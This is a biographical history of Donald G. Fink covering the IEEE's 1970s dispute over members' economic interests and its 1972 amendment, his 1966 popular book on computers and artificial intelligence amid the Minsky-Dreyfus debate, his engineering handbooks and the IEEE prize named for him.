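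In November 1970 the IEEE's president, John Granger, told members in *Spectrum* that he did not expect jobs to become more secure, but he opposed having the institute lobby on their behalf. He argued that engineers could inform the public about technical facts, but that choosing national priorities was a political matter and the profession would lose respect if it claimed special influence over it. Many members took this as indifference. When the next president, James Mulligan, went to hear their views, a crowd in Columbus, Ohio, turned openly hostile.

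Fink at first sided with Granger. In 1970 the board had asked him to study the legal and financial consequences of taking on social and economic questions. Early in 1971 he met with Mulligan and John Guarrera, an incoming director who wanted the IEEE to act. As Guarrera remembered it, Fink and the IEEE's lawyer opposed any involvement in policy because it would endanger the institute's tax exemption. US law barred an organization of its type from devoting a "substantial part" of its resources to lobbying. The worry was reasonable, since the IRE had once had to defend its exemption over the trade exhibitions at its conventions.

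(ETHW also has Fink writing that engineers are "workers subject to the whims of management". The words stand among extracts from members' letters and do not sound like the IEEE's senior manager, so they probably belong to one of the letter-writers.)

In the spring of 1971 a group of members petitioned to amend the IEEE's constitution to make its members' economic well-being the primary purpose, with science and education second. The proposal, known as the Galindo petition after one of its sponsors, needed two-thirds of the votes and failed. ETHW reports that 71 percent of the "international membership" voted no while 52 percent of US members voted yes. The first figure must refer to members outside the United States, because Americans made up most of the IEEE. Robert Rivers, who led a committee of activist members, said about half of the overall vote was in favor.

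Rivers had come to the issue while trying to recruit members for the IEEE's microwave group. Engineers asked him what they would get for their dues when they could read the journals in a library and attend the meetings without joining. He first proposed keeping the journals from non-members, which brought him furious letters, and then concluded that engineers lacked help with their careers.

### The amendment of 1972

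The board changed course after the Galindo vote. It approved money for a Washington office in November 1971 and sent US members a questionnaire in January 1972. More than two-thirds of those who replied wanted the IEEE to take up professional matters, including economic ones. In March the board proposed its own amendment.

The new text kept the scientific and educational purposes first and added a second purpose, "professional, directed toward the advancement of the standing of the members". The IEEE could pursue this purpose by publishing surveys and reports, working with public bodies and other societies, and setting standards of qualification and ethical conduct. It could not bargain collectively over pay, benefits or working conditions. The amendment also committed the IEEE to improving the quality of life everywhere through technology and helping people understand how technology affects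 public welfare. Because the pressure came from Americans in a worldwide society, the amendment allowed programs for members in a single country.

Christiansen, who had become editor of *Spectrum* that January and was well placed to know, credits Fink with drafting the amendment. ETHW says only that the board devised it. Rivers's committee had sent the board a draft that included "equitable compensation" among the IEEE's aims. The board left that out and added the ban on bargaining, which Rivers found strange, though he called the result an acceptable compromise. Most likely the board decided the policy under pressure from members and Fink worded it. That would also explain why he drafted a measure so close to what he had opposed a year earlier.

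Fink then presented the change to the members in *Blueprint for change* (1972), which took up six pages of the June *Spectrum*. The IEEE distributed the article to all members. According to Christiansen, it explained how the need for a wider role had arisen and what the change would involve. Al Clavin, the president of the microwave group, urged everyone to read it.

### Arguments before the vote

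That August the microwave and antenna groups devoted a joint newsletter to the amendment and the coming elections. Its editor, Rodrigue (1972), admitted in *A Word About This Issue* that the contents leaned toward the activists. He had asked four "conservative" members for their views, and two replied in time.

The supporters mainly argued that engineers would turn to labor unions if the IEEE did nothing. Clavin told managers in particular that unions were already coming into many plants. John Damonte, president of the antenna group, wrote that employers and the government treated engineers as a commodity. He wanted pensions that moved with the worker, written procedures for layoffs and public money for retraining. R. Mittra pointed out that engineering societies in Scandinavia, Germany and Switzerland had long looked after their members' economic as well as technical interests.

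Bruno Weinschel made the fullest case against the change. Most engineers worked for companies, many of which paid for their IEEE dues and their attendance at its meetings. He warned that employers might withdraw that support if the IEEE became involved in labor relations. He also thought the activists had misread the problem. In his view, older engineers had specialized too narrowly, would not move and took little interest in what customers needed or could afford, and a pension law would not change that. He argued that American engineers already earned two to four times as much as those in Israel, Germany or England.

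Weinschel was right that the IEEE depended on employers, but his explanation of the layoffs, that engineers were too narrow, is weak. Unemployment had risen tenfold in a few years, and engineers had not become narrower fast enough to account for that. Cuts in federal spending explain the timing much better.

Howard Hamilton, a candidate for the board, objected for a different reason. He wrote that job security was a problem for all engineers, so the organizations of licensed professional engineers should speak for them. Rivers answered that those organizations had never been effective for engineers on a company payroll. Hamilton nonetheless told the activists that he supported the board's amendment, as did the five other regional candidates who answered their questionnaire. The second "conservative" to reply, R. C. Hansen, went further than most of the activists. He disliked unions, but thought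 engineers would fall behind without one and wanted the IEEE to organize it.

Victor Galindo supported the board's text and warned that the IEEE might split if it failed. He maintained that the text was essentially the same as the previous year's petition, although its wording differed considerably, keeping technical work first and ruling out bargaining. Galindo was focusing on the qualifications clause, which he hoped to use to limit the number of engineers, as he believed physicians limited their own numbers.

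### After the vote

Ballots were due on November 1, 1972, and the amendment passed with 86 or 86.6 percent in favor. ETHW gives both figures but not the number of votes. A year earlier, the Galindo petition had won only about half the vote. The board's backing and the gentler wording probably both helped the 1972 amendment.

The amendment strengthened the basis for work that had already begun. In May 1972, for instance, Guarrera had asked a committee of the House of Representatives, on behalf of the IEEE and three other societies, that workers gain full rights to their pensions within five years. After the vote, the IEEE's US Activities Committee took charge of pensions, employment practices, government relations and manpower planning. It later became a full board and is now IEEE-USA.

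The tax problem that Fink and the lawyer identified in 1971 was real, but it was not a reason to stay out of policy altogether. In 1973 the IEEE switched to a category of non-profit organization that could lobby more freely, and it set up a separate foundation to receive tax-deductible gifts. Its lawyers later decided it could return to its old status.

The clause on ethical conduct soon became relevant. In March 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California had told three engineers to resign or be fired, apparently for leaking their concerns about the safety of its new trains. They sued, and the IEEE received a request to support them in court, but it had no written code of ethics to cite. According to ETHW, the IEEE's leaders scrambled to produce one, but Rivers's committee had already recommended a code by early January, two months before the ultimatum. The board adopted a code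 in 1974, and the IEEE cited it in a brief arguing that engineers had a duty to protect the public and that firing them for doing so was unlawful. The parties settled. In 1978 the board added procedures for disciplining members and for supporting those whose employers punished them for following the code.

### Honors and later posts

Fink retired in 1974, the year that Guarrera became president of the IEEE. The institute made Fink director emeritus for life, and for two more years he worked as its consultant and as operations director of the Association for Cooperation in Engineering.

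Fink received several honors while he was running the IEEE. Eta Kappa Nu elected him an eminent member, its highest grade, in 1965. It had inducted only 101 eminent members by 2004, according to Swedberg, and the preface to Swedberg's book lists Fink among the leaders of the IEEE, not among the inventors. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 1969, and the US Army gave him its Outstanding Civilian Service Medal in 1972. The IEEE later awarded him its Founders Medal, in 1978 according to Christiansen but 1977 according to other lists, and its Centennial Medal in 1984.

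In 1971 Fink joined a presidential advisory group on moving unemployed scientists and engineers into health care. For the National Research Council, he chaired a board on international organizations and a committee on the international exchange of scientific and technical information. Christiansen adds that Fink chaired the science programs of the United Nations Economic and Social Council from 1976 to 1981. After Fink's death in 1996, his friends set up a project in his name to study ethics in engineering.

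## The 1966 book on artificial intelligence and the engineering handbooks

Fink was in his fourth year as general manager of the IEEE when Anchor Books, Doubleday's paperback division, published his *Computers and the Human Mind: An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (Fink, 1966). He had written one earlier popular book for Anchor, *The Physics of Television* (1960), with David M. Lutyens. Nearly everything else he had published was for engineers and technicians.

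It is uncertain why Fink, a television and radar engineer, took up artificial intelligence. The reviews and catalog entries for the book do not include his reasons, so the only clues are the series it appeared in and the places where he had worked.

### The Science Study Series

Both popular books belonged to the Science Study Series, which grew out of a campaign to change how American high schools taught physics. MIT professors Jerrold Zacharias and Francis Friedman organized the Physical Science Study Committee in 1956. They wanted a course built on a few broad principles and real laboratory work, with less detail about current technology. Federal money for science teaching grew sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and by the 1964–65 school year about half of American high-school physics students were using the committee's materials.

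The committee commissioned the series to go with the course. It asked scientists to write short books about their own subjects, for adults as well as students. Anchor sold the first ones for 95 cents, and Wesleyan University Press distributed them to schools. The first five, on the neutron, magnets, soap bubbles, echoes and the age of the earth, came out in September 1959. Friedman sat on the editorial board, as did Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. The planners expected the series to run to more than 70 volumes, and more than 50 came out.

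Fink was on the list of future authors by the fall of 1959, when Anchor was already announcing *The Physics of Television* for early 1960. The book was later translated into ten languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Afrikaans.

The series covered more subjects than the course, which was meant to play down technology and was a slightly odd fit for a book about television. *Science study series*, a listing in a Japanese library catalog, includes Robert Page on the origin of radar (1962), John R. Pierce on electrons and waves (1964), and books on bird migration, nerves and muscles, and the history of chemistry. *Computers and the Human Mind* was number 43. Heinemann published a London edition under the same number in 1966.

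### From television to computers

Fink wrote for Anchor, and the book took the form it did, because of the series. He had already written one successful volume, so an editor looking for someone to explain computers could reasonably have gone back to him. Fink may also have suggested the subject himself.

Fink had also worked near computers for some years at Philco, which built them. The IRE, and then the IEEE, published a good deal of the early work on artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", for years the standard survey of the field, appeared in the *Proceedings of the IRE* in January 1961. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman drew on scattered conference volumes and journals, including the *Proceedings*, for *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first well-known collection of papers on the subject.

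In about 1964 Howard Campaigne, an analyst at the National Security Agency, wrote a short paper on the future of computers. He argued that if people could build a thinking machine, they must do so as "a matter of self-respect". Ptak (2011), a bookseller who posted the paper, points out that its six-page bibliography is as long as the paper itself. Many of the entries come from the *Transactions* of the IRE and the IEEE, the journals of their specialist groups.

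Fink could therefore get the papers easily and ask the people who wrote them about the work, though none of this shows that he read them. He had stopped editing the *Proceedings* more than three years before Minsky's survey came out, and the two societies published on everything from antennas to power lines. He had already explained a new technology that other people had invented in *Principles of Television Engineering*, and he now did the same with computers, this time for readers who knew no engineering.

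### What the book covered

The subtitle is misleading. According to a notice in the *Review of Metaphysics* (1966), signed only E. A. R., the book mainly explains the logic, structure and operation of computers. Fink sketched some approaches to artificial intelligence, computer creativity and comparisons between computers and brains, but these were "not his main concern". The reviewer found the book very readable, mostly nontechnical and well suited to readers with more than a casual interest but less than a professional's knowledge.

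That short notice gives only one reader's view, but the reader was writing for philosophers, who would have cared most about the chapters on minds. It seems safest to describe the book as an introduction to computers that ends with artificial intelligence. It was fairly long for the series, with a bibliography on pages 291 and 292.

The comparison between computers and the brain was already well known. A nerve cell either fires or doesn't, much as a switch in a computer is either on or off, so it was natural to ask whether the brain is a computer too. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped design the first stored-program computers, examined this question in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He found that nerve cells were thousands of times slower than electronic circuits and far less precise. The brain made up for this by having a huge number of them work at the same time,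 while the computers of the day performed one step at a time. He concluded that the brain probably used a kind of mathematics quite unlike the kind people write down.

Creative Computing's *Primer on Artificial Intelligence* (1977), written for the magazine's hobbyist readers, quotes one sentence by Fink on creativity: "At best, today's computers can only assist man in creative work." The primer gives no page number, but its bibliography lists only one work by Fink, the 1966 book, so the sentence almost certainly comes from there.

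In the 1950s, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson at the University of Illinois produced a string quartet with a computer. They programmed it to pick notes at random and reject any that broke the rules of composition they had given it. Nobody chose the individual notes, but people wrote the rules and decided which results to keep. "Assist" is therefore a fair word for what the computer did, whether or not Fink discussed this case.

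The primer cites Fink's sentence to support the claim that computers have no creative purpose and that researchers would have to find a way to supply one. The sentence can't support all of that, because it is only about what computers could do at the time. It makes no prediction about later computers, so nothing that happened afterward could make it right or wrong.

### The argument over thinking machines

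By the time the book came out, the public had been reading about intelligent machines for years. In *Thinking machines*, the psychologist Miller (1966) joked that dozens of new articles and books on minds and machines appeared every day. Miller thought people had been asking about them almost continuously for three hundred years, and wrote more as the machines became more complex.

Burck (1964) had discussed the popular worry in *Fortune*, in *Will the computer outwit man*. He opens with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, then argues that the computer had given these old fears some substance, because it was the first invention to show something like human intelligence and researchers were extending its abilities. Some of those researchers were very confident. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any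 work a man can do within twenty years.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought the confidence had no basis. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, had brought him in as a consultant, and it issued his resulting paper, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in December 1965. He argued that work on games, translation and problem-solving had each produced quick early results and then very little. His explanation was that people do not think by running through lists of possibilities. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks interesting and only then starts to count out moves, whereas a program had to count from the beginning. If this kind of noticing could not be broken down into explicit steps, faster computers and longer programs would not help.

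The slowdown Dreyfus described was real, but it could not show that the obstacle was permanent. That conclusion depended entirely on the account of human thinking, which researchers in the field did not accept. The difficulty itself was harder to dismiss, and more than ten years later Creative Computing still described the need for programmers to spell out every alternative as the basic unsolved problem.

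*Scientific American* presented the opposing view in September 1966, in an issue devoted to computers and information. McCarthy's *Information* (1966) introduced the issue, and Minsky contributed the article on artificial intelligence. He described programs that could already do things most people would say required some thought, such as solving the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests or algebra problems stated in ordinary English. He expected much more once programs could improve themselves, because each improvement would make the next one easier. He thought machines would eventually show what people call intuition and consciousness, but would not guess how soon.

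Fink cannot have been answering Minsky's article, because his book was already in print when the article appeared. The *Review of Metaphysics* carried a notice of the book that same month. He had little time to take Dreyfus's paper into account, since it came out only months before the book, and neither the reviewer nor the primer connects Fink with *Fortune*. His one surviving sentence does not show whether he sided with Minsky or Dreyfus. Both could have agreed that the computers of 1966 were at best assistants in creative work, since their disagreement was about what would come later.

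### The handbooks

Fink spent far more of his life on the handbooks than on the book on computers. He edited three for McGraw-Hill and was still working on two of them in retirement.

An engineering handbook is a reference book for people who already have the training but cannot remember everything, or who have to do a job slightly outside their own specialty. Suppose an engineer wants to run power to a motor 100 feet away through ordinary No. 12 copper wire. A table gives the wire's resistance as about 1.59 ohms per 1,000 feet. The current has to go out and come back, which makes 200 feet of wire and about 0.32 ohms. If the motor draws 15 amperes:

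voltage lost = 15 × 0.32 = about 4.8 volts

That is 4 percent of a 120-volt supply, and the engineer can decide whether to pay for thicker wire. Anyone with a physics textbook could derive the method, but the handbook prints the measured and checked number next to the formula that uses it.

Such a book needs an editor partly to keep its sections consistent. The figure of 1.59 ohms, for example, is right at 20 °C, but copper's resistance rises with temperature, and the figure becomes about 1.93 at 75 °C, a normal temperature for a wire carrying a heavy load. If the specialists on materials and wiring use different temperatures, a reader who combines their figures will get the wrong answer, even though neither specialist has made a mistake. The editor has to divide up the field, find an expert for each part and get them all to use the same units, symbols and conditions. He also decides what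 to drop, because every new edition has to make room for new subjects and few specialists volunteer to shorten their own sections.

Fink had done similar work on the papers of the two television standards committees. His first handbook, the *Television Engineering Handbook*, came out in 1957, a little over three years after the United States adopted its color standard, so engineers could look up the black-and-white and color systems in one place. K. Blair Benson, who later wrote a book on high-definition television with Fink, edited a new handbook under the same title in 1986.

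The much older *Standard Handbook for Electrical Engineers* first appeared in 1907, when electrical engineering still largely meant power, and it remained the power engineer's standard reference. Fink and John M. Carroll, a former editor at *Electronics*, took it over for the tenth edition in 1968. H. Wayne Beaty replaced Carroll from the eleventh edition on. Fink's name was still on the fifteenth edition, published in 2006, ten years after his death, presumably in recognition of his earlier work.

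Fink edited the *Electronics Engineers' Handbook* (1975) with A. A. McKenzie, his old colleague from *Electronics*. The book was new and came out the year after Fink retired from the IEEE, so the two men must have done much of the work while Fink was still running the institute. Christiansen had replaced McKenzie by the 1989 edition.

### The Fink prize

In 1979 the IEEE's board of directors created the Donald G. Fink Prize Paper Award for the best survey, review or tutorial paper in any of the institute's publications. The institute began presenting the award annually in 1981, although some summaries date the first award to 1979. Winners received a certificate and money.

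Survey papers seldom contain a discovery, so they tend not to win societies' prizes for original research. Writing one still takes a good deal of work, because the author has to read a scattered literature, settle on one set of terms and explain the results to engineers from other fields. Fink had been doing roughly that since he joined *Electronics* in 1934.

The IEEE gave the award for the last time in 2016, to thirteen people, led by Timothy York, for a paper on cameras that detect the polarization of light, the direction in which its waves vibrate (IEEE, 2016). Some animals can see polarization, but people cannot. The paper combined work from biology, optics, materials science and electronics, and covered medical uses of the cameras. It had appeared in the *Proceedings*, which Fink had once edited.
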